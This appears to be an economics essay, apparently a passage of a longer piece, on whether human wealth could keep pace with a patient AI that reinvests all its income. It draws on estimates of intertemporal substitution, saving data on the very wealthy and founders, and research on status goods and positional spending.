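In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell describes two people, one of whom soon has enough of what machines can provide, while the other never does, perhaps because they want to explore the universe. If both are rational, the explorer saves more and eventually owns most of the wealth. Total human wealth could therefore eventually grow almost as fast as the explorer's, even if most humans spend freely. Only a small and unusual group of humans would then have kept up with patient AI.

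If everyone saved like this, though, returns might not stay high. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2025) models owners of capital who get a constant benefit from each unit of wealth and a logarithmic benefit from consumption. The wealthier they become, the lower the return they are willing to accept. By the time the economy settles, the return has fallen so far that they consume all their income. Their spending never exceeds a fixed limit, and *C*/*H* approaches zero as their wealth grows. A patient AI in that economy would gain on them only very slowly, because there would be so little income to reinvest.

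### Estimates of η

Economists can estimate η from how people's spending responds to interest rates. They usually report the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is how many percentage points consumption growth rises when the return rises by one point. With a constant η, this elasticity equals 1/η, which is also the share of income that people reinvest when returns are very high.

*Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2013) collected 2,735 estimates of this elasticity from 169 published studies. The average was 0.5, which corresponds to an η of 2. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger, which should not happen if researchers publish everything they find. A negative estimate makes no theoretical sense, so researchers may discard it as a fluke but publish a large estimate that is just as much a fluke. An imprecise estimate also has to be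 large to be statistically significant. Havranek calculates that researchers may have reported only about a quarter of their negative estimates.

After correcting for this, Havranek gets an elasticity of about zero from studies of whole economies and about 0.2 from studies of households. For households that own assets, the most relevant group here, it is 0.3 to 0.4. Havranek considers values above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence. The published version, *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2015), adds that selective reporting distorts the average estimate far more than researchers' choice of method does, except for the choice between household and economy-wide data.

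With these numbers, a ρ of 1% and a return of 30%, the formula implies that asset owners would consume between 61% and 71% of their income. Even with an elasticity of 0.8, they would consume 23%. In the middle of Havranek's range for asset owners, consumption would make human wealth grow about 20 percentage points a year more slowly than a patient AI's, so it would halve relative to the AI's every three and a half years.

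More recent work also finds low elasticities. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) estimates them from how spending and interest rates respond to oil price shocks, and cites similar findings by Ring from Norwegian data on wealth taxes. Wealth taxes are a useful test because they lower the return that wealthy people keep. If the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect, people respond by saving more.

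Meta-analyses that also draw on evidence such as insurance purchases and income tax schedules give a lower η, around 1.5 or 1.6 for Britain and the United States. At a 30% return, an η of 1.6 means consuming 40% of income. Part of the disagreement arises because the inverse of an average differs from the average of the inverses. The usual regressions may also miss the true elasticity when people cannot borrow freely, as *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* notes.

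Most of these estimates suggest an η above 1, and so a large consumption gap, but they describe people with ordinary incomes and ordinary returns. Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, published a proposal to weight the costs and benefits of public policies by people's incomes. A dollar would get a weight of 5 at an income of about $14,000, after taxes and benefits, and a weight of 0.2 at $140,000, which implies an η of about 1.4. This range covers about 85% of American households. The weights stay at 5 below it and at 0.2 above it, because researchers know little about marginal utility at those incomes. An income that grew at 30% a year would cross the whole range in less than nine years.

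Extrapolating further could overestimate or underestimate saving. If η keeps rising with consumption, as it does with exponential utility, people who want wealth only for their own consumption would consume nearly everything. If they also want it for some other purpose, which ordinary households may never be rich enough to pursue, they could reinvest nearly everything. It would be hard to tell which case is right by surveying people with $100,000 a year.

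The 1% assumed for ρ may also be too low. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova combine the results of laboratory and field experiments in *Individual Discount Rates* and estimate a discount rate of 33% a year, after correcting for publication bias. With ρ that high, people would run down their wealth even at a 30% return. At a 100% return, a person with an η of 1 would consume 33% of their income instead of 1%. Such experiments usually offer small sums over short periods, so they may reveal little about how someone would manage a fortune. Still, an η close to 1 keeps the gap small only if people are also patient.

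### Spending future riches in advance

People who expect AI to make them much richer may save less, stop saving or borrow against their future income before it does. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the Ramsey rule to this case. Interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. With an η of 1 and a ρ of 1%, expected growth of 30% a year would push the real (after-inflation) interest rate to 31%. Fear that AI will kill everyone has a similar effect, because people see no point in saving for a future they don't expect to see.

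Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds and with forecasts covering 89 countries. They also discuss two exceptions. New goods can keep marginal utility high, as Trammell points out. Or people may care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, in which case a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would give them no reason to save less.

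While humans own practically everything, one human's debt is another human's asset. Spending in advance of the boom then leaves the world with less capital, but it does not move wealth from humans to AIs. Once patient AIs can lend, spending in advance does move wealth to them, because humans who borrowed from them to live well before the boom would owe them part of the proceeds.

Bond markets are a puzzling guide to what investors expect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

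In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption, or see less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or a post-scarcity economy. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI may be shifting income to wealthy people who save a lot, as in Caballero's model, or it may make government debt safer by improving public finances. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, so the fall in yields is weak evidence that people are saving more.

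### What the return is measured in

The calculations so far use a single return, but Trammell points out in the conversation with Patel that the interest rate may become ambiguous. Suppose every robot can build 100 robots in a year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. If the price of a robot falls by 99% relative to a ballet ticket, an investor who began the year with one robot can buy as many tickets at the end as at the beginning. The investor's return is about 10,000% measured in robots but zero measured in ballet tickets.

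Whether a person waits to consume depends on the return measured in the things they want. If they mostly want ballet, they have no incentive to wait, but they are no richer either. With an η of 2 and a ρ of 1%, they would consume 0.5% of their wealth each year, and a patient AI that also owned robots would gain on them by only half a percentage point a year. If the things they wanted became cheap as quickly as robots did, the same person would consume about half of an enormous income. Their wealth would grow tenfold in a year, while the AI's would grow a hundredfold.

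So if η is above 1 and people have no other reason to save, the consumption gap is widest when the goods they want become abundant. It is much narrower when machines get cheap but those goods stay scarce.

Returns can also differ between safe and risky investments. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the extra return on shares over safe investments rises from 6% to over 20%. In such an economy, people who kept their money in government bonds, even if they spent nothing, would fall behind a patient AI that owned shares.

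### Racing for a share of the AI economy

People might also save a great deal before advanced AI arrives because their wealth at that point will determine how much of the new economy they control. Maresca (2025) models this motive in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, all households start out equally rich and do not know when the technology will come. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. Wages that people once earned go to whoever controls the AI workers, and in the main version each household controls a share of these workers proportional to its wealth.

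Maresca uses two sets of forecasts for the arrival date, one based on estimates by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus. If wealth does not affect who controls the AI workers, households behave much as Chow and colleagues predict. They spend in anticipation of future growth, and saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. The one-year interest rate is about 3%.

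When wealth does matter, households start by saving around 80% of what the economy produces. The one-year interest rate rises to 9.85% with Cotra's forecasts and 16.34% with those from Metaculus, where more of the probability falls in the next few years. Giving the rich a more than proportional share of the AI workers changes little, and even in the most extreme version the rate reaches only 18.51%. The return on productive capital falls because households are building so much of it, but they accept the lower return for the control that capital will give them.

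Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves to get ahead of the others, but because they all do, none gets ahead and all have given up consumption for nothing. If patient AIs were also competing for wealth, the sacrifice would not be wasted, because human rivalry would raise the wealth of humans as a group.

Maresca calls the predicted saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less. The model uses an η of 1, which is lower than most estimates, and assumes everyone has thought carefully about when AI will arrive. This motive for saving also disappears when the technology arrives, because the model then fixes each household's share of the AI workers forever. In reality, people might keep competing for control long afterwards. If they don't, this saving would give humans a larger starting share but would not stop the consumption gap from eroding it.

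### If nobody spends or invests the surplus

Imas uses the island of fish and coconuts to show what happens when satiated owners do nothing with their surplus. Self-operating nets first replace the workers who catch fish, and those workers move to the coconut groves. Then an automatic harvester replaces the workers there too. The 100 workers now have no income, so they buy nothing. The 10 owners still want only 200 items a day between them, so most of the machines stand idle, although they could produce 10,000 items a day.

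Imas also gives a numerical example. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents. At first, workers receive 60% of income and the economy produces 100 units. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5% and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise the basic level of consumption slightly, from 38 to 40 units, but so much income has shifted to owners, who spend less of it, that output falls to about 52 units even though the economy could produce far more than before.

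This version assumes that the owners' savings don't fund any investment. Normally, when people want to save more, interest rates fall and companies borrow the money to invest. Imas adds investment to the model and finds that demand can still collapse if interest rates cannot fall far enough. Keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Without that rise in investment, output falls to about 37.

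Imas does not expect any of this to happen. AI will probably replace workers more gradually, and governments would step in, for instance with social insurance or a public fund that pays everyone a dividend. The owners would also have to reach a hard limit to their wants, although people have always found new things to buy, and leave their savings uninvested. Patel finds this last condition crazy in a world with advanced AI, because owners would want to build more data centres and chip factories. That seems right. Investing more than half of output is roughly what one would expect where machines build more machines and patient AIs want to own them, though it sounds impossible in an economy that only sells people goods such as fish.

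Saving can also fall short because the people who used to save now earn less. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. As software replaces programmers, wages fall and the young have less to save. Capital becomes scarce and its return rises, but the young earn too little to save more in response. In one simulation, where people save little, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, automation leaves people permanently better off.

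A patient AI would change both scenarios, since it could do the investing that humans did not. The economy as a whole might then keep growing rapidly, but humans who left their surplus idle would fall behind the AI as quickly as if they had consumed it. At a 30% return, their share would halve relative to the AI's about every two years and four months.

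## What the very wealthy spend and save

A few thousand people already have far more money than the households in ordinary surveys, and they are the closest thing to a test of whether people run out of things they want.

The share of income that the very wealthy save depends on what counts as income. Suppose a founder's shares rise in value by $10 billion in a year, and the founder receives a $100 million dividend and spends it all. The founder consumed about 1% of their income if the rise in share value counts, and all of it if only the dividend counts. Much of the disagreement about whether the rich save more comes from this choice of definition.

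### Saving rates by income

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, measured saving using three American surveys. The survey that covers the rich best interviewed the same households in 1983 and 1989 and deliberately included many with high incomes. They calculated each household's saving rate by dividing the rise in its net worth, after inflation, by six years of income. Among 728 working-age households, the median saving rate was about 1% in the poorest fifth, 24% in the richest fifth, 37% in the top 5% and 51% in the top 1%.

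People save more in years when their income is unusually high, so Dynan and colleagues also ranked households by signs of lasting income. When they used income from six years earlier, the saving rate still rose from 2% in the bottom fifth to 25% in the top fifth and 46% in the top 1%. Households without a high school diploma saved 6%, and those with a college degree saved 32%.

These rates probably overstate how much the richest households save. Saving included the rising value of their houses and shares, but income excluded gains on assets they had not sold. When Dynan and colleagues removed most of these gains in another of the surveys, the saving rate of the top fifth fell from 19% to 14%. The top 1% also consisted of only about a hundred households, nearly all of them much less wealthy than billionaires.

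### Saving by holding

Norway taxes wealth, so its government records what every household owns, owes and earns. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2025) uses these records for 2006 to 2015, a total of 33.4 million yearly observations of individuals. It measures both net saving, which is income minus consumption, ignoring changes in asset prices, and gross saving, which is the whole change in a household's net worth.

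Median net saving was about 7% of income almost everywhere between the 25th and 99th percentiles of wealth. Gross saving rose steeply with wealth and reached about 50% in the top 1%.

Fagereng and colleagues explain the difference with two people who each earn $100,000 and save $10,000. The first has no other assets, while the second has $1 million in assets that rise in value by 2%. If the second person keeps the $20,000 gain invested, their gross saving is $30,000 out of $120,000, or 25%, compared with 10% for the first, even though both consume $90,000. Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding".

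The standard theory predicts this flat net saving rate if η is constant. The paper's simplest model gives the same formula as the Ramsey rule, in which people reinvest (*r* − ρ)/(η*r*) of their income however rich they are. Norwegians at the 30th and 98th percentiles both consumed about 93% of their income before capital gains, so by this measure the richer group was no closer to satiation.

People may also hold on to gains in wealth for reasons other than already having all they want to consume. House prices in Oslo rose by 4.8% a year after inflation, while rents rose by less than 1%. A homeowner whose house doubles in price still has the same house and would have to pay more for another, so the gain gives them little reason to consume more.

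An AI boom could be different because machines and companies might earn more, rather than just rise in price. In the models Fagereng and colleagues use, the wealthy save a smaller share of their income, not counting capital gains, if income from assets grows faster than wages. Fagereng and colleagues also cite research in which people spend more out of dividends than out of equal capital gains. So if AI companies paid out their profits, their owners might consume more than shareholders do now when their shares rise in price.

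The Norwegian results may not apply to the very wealthiest people or to other countries. Net saving rates in the top 1% vary so much that Fagereng and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about that group. Housing makes up 45% of the top 1%'s net worth in Norway but 23% in the United States. A similar study of Sweden found negative net saving among the wealthiest 40%.

American studies have measured the saving of the wealthy less directly. As Fagereng and colleagues recount, Saez and Zucman (2016) followed groups such as the top 1% over time rather than individuals, although people move in and out of these groups. They found large differences in saving between the groups, but Smith, Zidar and Zwick found much smaller ones after estimating capital gains differently. Mian, Straub and Sufi added companies' retained profits to their shareholders' saving, using national totals, whereas the Norwegian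 study used each company's accounts. Straub has separately compared people's consumption with their permanent income, the lasting part of their earnings, which researchers must estimate because no record contains it.

Capital gains matter in the United States too. *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2025) estimates that the top 1% receive 45% of them. Owners cash in so few of their gains that the effective tax rate on those gains is only 5%. But *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025), which uses direct records of lifetime earnings and a broader definition of wealth, concludes that recent studies may have gone too far in attributing the higher saving of the rich exclusively to capital gains.

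### What four founders could have spent

Billionaires do not publish what they spend, so researchers have to infer it. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched 98% of the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. They treat consumption at the top as negligible and write that saving rates there "tend towards 100%". This is an assumption, since tax returns do not record spending.

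Tax returns give a rough upper limit on how much the 400 spend. In 2018–2020 their economic income, which includes their share of profits that companies did not pay out, was about 5.5% of their wealth a year. About 40% of this appeared as income on their personal tax returns, and personal income taxes took 0.6% of their wealth. That left about 1.6% of their wealth a year to spend, give away or reinvest, apart from anything they borrowed.

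Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, used company filings to reconstruct the finances of Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Between the start of 2019 and the end of 2025, the four men's combined stakes in their companies rose from $132 billion to $856 billion and averaged $403 billion. The last column shows the average yearly amount as a share of that $403 billion.

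| 2019–2025, all four together | Total | Yearly share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the value of their stakes | $723 billion | 25.6% |
| Their share of company profits, before tax | $128 billion | 4.6% |
| All taxes, including company taxes | $27.8 billion | 1.0% |
| Shares they gave away | $17.4 billion | 0.6% |
| Personal income after income tax | $12.9 billion | 0.46% |
| Borrowing against their shares | $3.1 billion | 0.1% |

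If the four spent all their after-tax income and everything they borrowed, they consumed $16 billion in total. That is 0.57% of their wealth a year, or about $570 million each a year. To estimate sales taxes, Boll and colleagues assume that the four consumed half of their after-tax income, which would be 0.23% of their wealth a year, or about $230 million each. The four could have consumed more than either estimate, because about 3% of their wealth at the end of 2025 was outside their companies, and they may have spent money from earlier share sales.

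Even at 0.57%, a patient AI earning the same return would take about 120 years to double its wealth relative to theirs. At 0.23%, it would take 300 years.

The four consumed far less than the Ramsey rule predicts. Someone with an η of 2 and a ρ of 1% who expected a return of only 6% would consume 3.5% of their wealth a year, six times the upper estimate. But their spending looks small partly because their wealth grew so fast, perhaps faster than they expected. Compared with what they owned at the start of 2019, $16 billion over seven years is 1.7% a year, still about half of what the rule predicts.

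In a June 2026 conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel used Zuckerberg as an example of someone who would rather accumulate wealth than spend it. Zuckerberg controls Meta and could have it pay out its profits for him to spend, but he prefers to let his wealth compound while Meta builds more data centres.

Zuckerberg's finances support at least the part about consumption. According to Boll and colleagues, his stake in Meta grew from $48 billion to $226 billion over the seven years, and he paid about $666 million in California income tax on his income from Meta. At the state's top rate of 13.3%, that implies $5 billion of taxable income, or about $7 billion before deductions if he deducted the legal maximum for charitable gifts. His pre-tax personal income from Meta was therefore about 3% or 4% of the rise in his stake.

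The four men's companies paid out only 3.7% of their after-tax profits as dividends and kept the rest. Zuckerberg therefore didn't need to be thrifty, since a shareholder who did nothing was reinvesting almost all of his share of the profits. Retained profits could help satiated humans keep up with patient AI, because a growing company would reinvest for them even if they forgot about their shares.

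### Why they hold on to it

People who want wealth only for their own consumption would usually consume far more than the founders do. With an η of 2, a ρ of 1% and a return of 6%, they would consume about 58% of their income. If their benefit from consumption approached a ceiling exponentially, they would consume nearly all of a large income. So the founders probably either have reached a hard satiation point or have another reason to hold wealth.

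Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that the richest households save more than their own or their heirs' future consumption can explain. A 40-year-old with $200 billion earning 5% a year would have to spend $11 billion every year to run out at 90. Carroll concludes that the simplest explanation is that people want wealth for its own sake, or for the power or social status that unspent wealth brings.

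In a simple version of this idea, the value of reinvesting one more unit, which was λ in the earlier model, falls as wealth grows instead of staying constant. Let *C* be consumption and *S* the wealth a person keeps. They consume until

*C*^(−η) = κ(*S* + γ)^(−θ)

The left side is the marginal utility of consumption. The right side replaces λ. In it, κ sets how much the person cares about wealth, and θ sets how quickly the benefit of an additional unit falls as wealth grows. The constant γ keeps the benefit of the first unit finite, so a poor person may prefer to hold no wealth for its own sake.

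If θ is smaller than η, the appeal of more wealth fades more slowly than the appeal of more consumption, so richer people consume a smaller share of their wealth. Suppose η is 2 and θ is 1. For people rich enough that γ no longer matters, consumption rises with the square root of wealth. Someone who consumes $400,000 a year with $10 million would consume $4 million with $1 billion and $40 million with $100 billion. *C*/*H* falls from 4% to 0.4% and then 0.04%, even though this person always wants to consume more.

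The alternatives to Carroll's explanation fit moderately rich people better than billionaires. One is that people save as a precaution. Dynan and colleagues simulated households that faced uncertain earnings and medical bills. High earners saved 17% of their income when young, while low earners saved nothing because the government would support them if things went badly. But a cautious billionaire would not keep nearly everything in one company. The four founders' stakes fell from $365 billion to $188 billion in 2022.

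Parents may also save for their children. If this were the main motive, households with children should save more than those without, but Dynan and colleagues found no evidence that they do. The comparison does not rule out saving for other bequests, such as those to charitable causes.

Taxes give founders a strong reason not to sell their shares. A Californian founder who sells can owe about 37% of the gain in federal and state income tax, whereas American law cancels the income tax on gains that people still hold when they die. This can explain why the founders sold so little, but it doesn't explain why they consumed so little, because a founder who wanted to consume more could avoid the tax by borrowing against the shares. Boll and colleagues found that only Zuckerberg had done this, borrowing $3.1 billion in a single year.

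Some fortunes are hard to spend because they are tied up in private businesses, which make up 58% of the wealth of the 400 richest Americans. An owner may struggle to sell part of a business without losing control. But shares in Meta or Nvidia are easy to sell, and when Dynan and colleagues left out households that ran their own businesses, the top 5% still saved 49% of their income.

Satiation and a desire for wealth or control therefore seem the most plausible explanations for the four founders. Researchers could try to separate the two by following founders who sell their companies for cash. A founder whose spending had been limited only by a lack of cash would start consuming much more. One who wanted control would buy or start another company. A satiated founder might use the money in almost any way or leave it untouched.

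Most rich people's saving may not need a special explanation. Fagereng and colleagues can account for Norwegian saving up to the 98th percentile without assuming that people value wealth for itself, although they do not rule out that possibility.

Unlike satiated people, those who value control have a reason to keep reinvesting. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell adds that people may want wealth for political, philosophical or religious influence. If their opponents want the same, each side has to keep accumulating wealth to avoid losing influence, and neither may ever decide it has enough.

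### Libraries, heirs and foundations

Imas replied to Patel that the great industrialists of the past eventually built libraries and bought things. He thinks people usually accumulate wealth partly to win the admiration of their peers and community, and at some point they spend it for that purpose. He also expects the rich to consume more once returns on capital fall, which fits the Ramsey rule if "more" means a larger share of their income.

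Patel answered that the industrialists gave their money away because they were going to die. Trammell agreed that some people have always wanted to accumulate without limit. He said "dissipation shocks", in which their children squandered the fortune or their foundations spent it, had kept them from taking over the economy.

The timing of this spending fits Patel's answer fairly well. Dynan and colleagues found little evidence that older households, rich or poor, run down their wealth. Wealth changes much more at death. According to Balkir and colleagues, 55 of the 400 richest Americans died between 2010 and 2019. For those who died single, deductions, mostly for gifts to charity, reduced the declared value of their estates by 55%. But the declared value was only 39% of Forbes's estimate of their wealth, so these figures provide little information about what happened to the other 61%.

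The rich also give while they are alive. The 400 gave away 0.6% of their wealth a year in 2018–2020, equal to 11% of their economic income. The four Californian founders gave away more in shares than they received in after-tax income.

Gifts do not always reduce humans' combined wealth, because a foundation that receives shares can keep them invested. But American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, nearly nine times the highest share that the founders seem to have consumed. If the recipients spend the money, the fortune falls behind a patient AI's much faster after the founder gives it away than before. At a 30% return, a foundation that paid out only the minimum would still reinvest most of its earnings.

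Patel says that heirs' wealth often grows more slowly than the economy. Some heirs surely spend too much, but he points out that before index funds existed, it was very hard to own a share of the whole economy. A few companies produced most of the growth, and a family that hadn't invested in them fell behind even if it lived modestly. Good AI advisers might help heirs avoid that mistake, so future heirs may lose less than past heirs did.

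Most of today's largest fortunes have not reached this stage. Boll and colleagues calculate that California's billionaires have been on the Forbes lists for a wealth-weighted average of 15 years. The founders' spending so far is a poor guide to what will happen to their money over a century, unless they live much longer than people do now or set up trusts that keep reinvesting.

### From a few founders to everyone

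A list of the richest people leaves out anyone who could have been on it but sold their shares early and spent the money. The low spending of the people on the list is therefore partly a result of this selection. The four founders are an extreme case because they are the four richest Californians after a boom that favoured the shares they had kept.

Fagereng and colleagues tested for a similar problem in Norway by grouping people according to how much they had saved over at least four earlier years. Within each group, net saving was still roughly flat across the wealth distribution and gross saving still rose, so lasting differences in thrift do not seem to explain their results. But the test covers an entire population, so it cannot show whether the same is true of a handful of billionaires who each held on to one very successful investment.

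Trammell and Patel argue that this selection would become stronger in an economy without wages, because persistent savers would keep pulling ahead. Until these savers own most of the wealth, total human consumption depends mostly on everyone else. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Richest 15 Centi-Billionaires See Wealth Surge 33 Percent over 2025* counts 935 American billionaires, with a combined $8.1 trillion. The 400 richest own about 4% of American household wealth. If they consumed nothing and the owners of the other 96% consumed 5% of their wealth a year, Americans as a whole would still consume 4.8% of theirs.

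Other people might not show the founders' restraint if they became as rich. Founders are unusual people, and one of the likeliest reasons for their restraint is that their shares give them control over companies they built. Someone who became rich through payments from a public fund would have no such company to control. The number of companies like Meta is also limited, so not everyone could control one.

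The founders' spending is small only relative to their wealth. If they really consume about $230 million each a year, human wants may not level off until each person consumes hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Giving everyone in the world that much at today's prices would take about 15,000 times what the world economy now produces. AI could make the yachts and aircraft much cheaper, but not the land or the staff whom the founders employ because they want a human in the job.

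## Status goods and things in fixed supply

Abundance cannot satisfy a wish to be richer than other people. If AI makes everyone a thousand times richer, their ranking by wealth stays the same. Keynes thought such relative needs might be insatiable, and the economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), had already argued that they were. In Veblen's view, people accumulate wealth mainly to rank above others. They soon get used to each gain and want to move further ahead, so "no general increase of the community's wealth" can come close to satisfying them.

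In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch gave a further reason why growth disappoints people. Once they have enough food, clothing and shelter, they turn to things that nobody can make more of, such as old master paintings, unspoilt coast and top jobs. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant the term "positional good" to cover everything in fixed or nearly fixed supply, because a buyer's position in the wealth ranking determines whether they get it. Most economists now follow Robert Frank, who used the term only for goods that people judge by comparison with what others have. The two categories of goods overlap, but access to the sea is in fixed supply even if nobody wants it to impress others.

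Hirsch argued that when too many people want such a good, they may crowd it, as when a new suburb cuts an older one off from the countryside. They may also bid up its price, or spend more and more years in education to qualify for it. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of the book, compared this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does. Hirsch considered all of this wasteful, but a higher price mostly moves money from buyer to seller, while extra years of education take up students' and teachers' time.

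*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) compares spending contests to arms races. People try to get ahead by spending more on goods where rank matters a lot, such as houses, and give up goods where it matters less, such as free time. Because everyone does the same, nobody gets ahead and everyone has less free time. The contest depends on rank mattering more for some goods than for others. If two countries cared as much about their rank in domestic consumption as about their rank in weapons, neither would gain by moving money from consumption to weapons.

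By the same reasoning, people will spend too much on housing and save too little if their neighbours can see their houses but not their pension funds. If neighbours can compare both, rivalry no longer gives people a reason to favour housing over saving.

Frank also defends the economist James Duesenberry's theory that a family saves a larger share of its income the higher it ranks among the people it compares itself with. This would explain why the rich save a larger share than the poor even though saving rates have stayed roughly constant as incomes have grown. If Duesenberry was right, how much today's billionaires save is a poor guide to how much a whole population of equally rich people would save, because AI cannot move everyone up the ranking.

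### How much people care about rank

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, where they would earn less but have more than everyone else. Rank mattered much less to respondents when the question was about vacation time.

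Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Only 33% would rather get €3,000 a month while others got €2,000 than get €4,000 while others got €6,000, although being ahead would have cost them a quarter of their income instead of half. For leisure, 25% chose to be ahead. Respondents who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank, which suggests that the questions measure what they are supposed to. Most earlier surveys used small classes or other convenience samples, so the German figures are probably a better guide to a whole population.

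These questions are about income, though, and someone who wants a higher income than other people doesn't have to spend it. Lotteries are better evidence about spending. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode and gives cash and a new BMW to every participant who lives there. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) found that people who had not taken part but lived next door to a winner spent more on cars. An earlier version, which the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, reports that having a winner next door raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by almost 7 percentage points, while most of the winners had got rid of the BMW.

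Some people spend more than they can afford when a neighbour becomes richer. Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2018), in *Peers' Income and Financial Distress*, studied lottery wins in a Canadian province where a typical postcode contains 13 households. A win of about C$29,000, the median annual income, raised bankruptcies among the winner's neighbours by 6.6% over the next three years. After larger wins, neighbours who went bankrupt had more valuable houses and cars, but not more valuable furniture, which is harder to see from the street. They also held more shares and other securities, so some may have been trying to catch up by investing.

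Rivalry can also spread spending through a society. *Expenditure Cascades* (Frank, Levine and Dijk, 2014) argues that when the rich build bigger houses, they change what people just below them consider acceptable, and so on down the income scale. Frank's earlier paper reports that the median new American house grew by about a third between 1980 and 2001, more than twice as much as standard theories predict from the growth of the median income. Easier mortgages could explain part of this, and people who buy new houses are usually richer than average.

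### What status spending does to humans' joint wealth

Competing for status can cost humans as a group a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what they buy and who sells it. In this example, humans and a patient AI each have 1,000 units invested at a return of 10%. Humans spend 40 of their 100 units of income on this competition and reinvest the other 60. The table shows invested wealth a year later, excluding the value of paintings and beaches.

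| What humans do with the 40 units | Humans | Patient AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a painting from another human, who invests the money | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1.00 |
| Burn fuel, materials and machine time on a display | 1,060 | 1,100 | 0.96 |
| Pay the AI for a summer on a beach it owns | 1,060 | 1,140 | 0.93 |
| Build more factories than the neighbours | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1.00 |

Buying the painting transfers money from one human to another, so humans together lose nothing, however high the price. Paying for the display reduces their combined wealth. If humans spent 40% of their income on displays every year, their wealth relative to the AI's would fall by more than half in 20 years.

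Renting the beach puts humans almost twice as far behind the AI as the display does, because the AI invests the rent. If humans bought the beach instead, they could resell it later, but they would have swapped investments that earn 10% for a beach that only gives them pleasure.

The factories count as reinvestment, and rivalry makes humans richer as a group. Rivals may not lose much even when they choose assets for their glamour. If they put the 40 units into sports teams that earn 5% instead of 10%, they earn 2 units less in the first year.

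Purchases often combine something in fixed supply with something that has to be produced. Someone who buys the highest penthouse in a city for 40 units might pay another human 30 for the site and spend 10 on the materials and machines needed to build the penthouse. Only the 10 uses up resources that could have been reinvested.

Frank has long argued for a tax on consumption, which would encourage people to compete by investing instead of by display. But the rich might resist it. In the model in *Cardinal Sins?*, people mostly consume more than they would if they didn't care about status, yet the plan that is best for society can leave the rich worse off. *Assume the Positional*, a reply to Frank, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that various mechanisms already reduce the waste, so the case for government action is weaker than he thinks.

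### Competing by investing

In the Forethought essay, Trammell argues that people will shift towards competing for status through investment, even without a tax. He expects the rich to bid up the prices of scarce things at first. But people can also win status by owning something productive that others admire. They already accept lower returns to own racehorses, newspapers and famous hotels, and Trammell sees some of the same motive in Elon Musk's founding of SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's founding of Blue Origin. In the purest case, people compete simply to be the richest. Like other persistent savers, people who compete this way would eventually own most of the wealth.

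The arithmetic supports Trammell's argument, but it is less reassuring for humans as a group than one might expect. Suppose people who compete by display start with 99% of human wealth and consume half their income, while people who compete by investing start with 1% and consume nothing. At a 10% return, the investors need about 99 years to own half of human wealth. By then, the ratio of human wealth to the wealth of an AI that reinvests all its income at the same return has fallen to about 2% of its starting value.

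After that the ratio levels off at 1%, because only the investors' original share has grown as fast as the AI's wealth. If humans began with 99% of all wealth and the AI with 1%, each would end up with about half. If the investors started with a fifth of human wealth instead, humans would end up with about 95% of all wealth. A shift towards investment therefore helps far more if it happens early, or if people who now compete by display change their habits.

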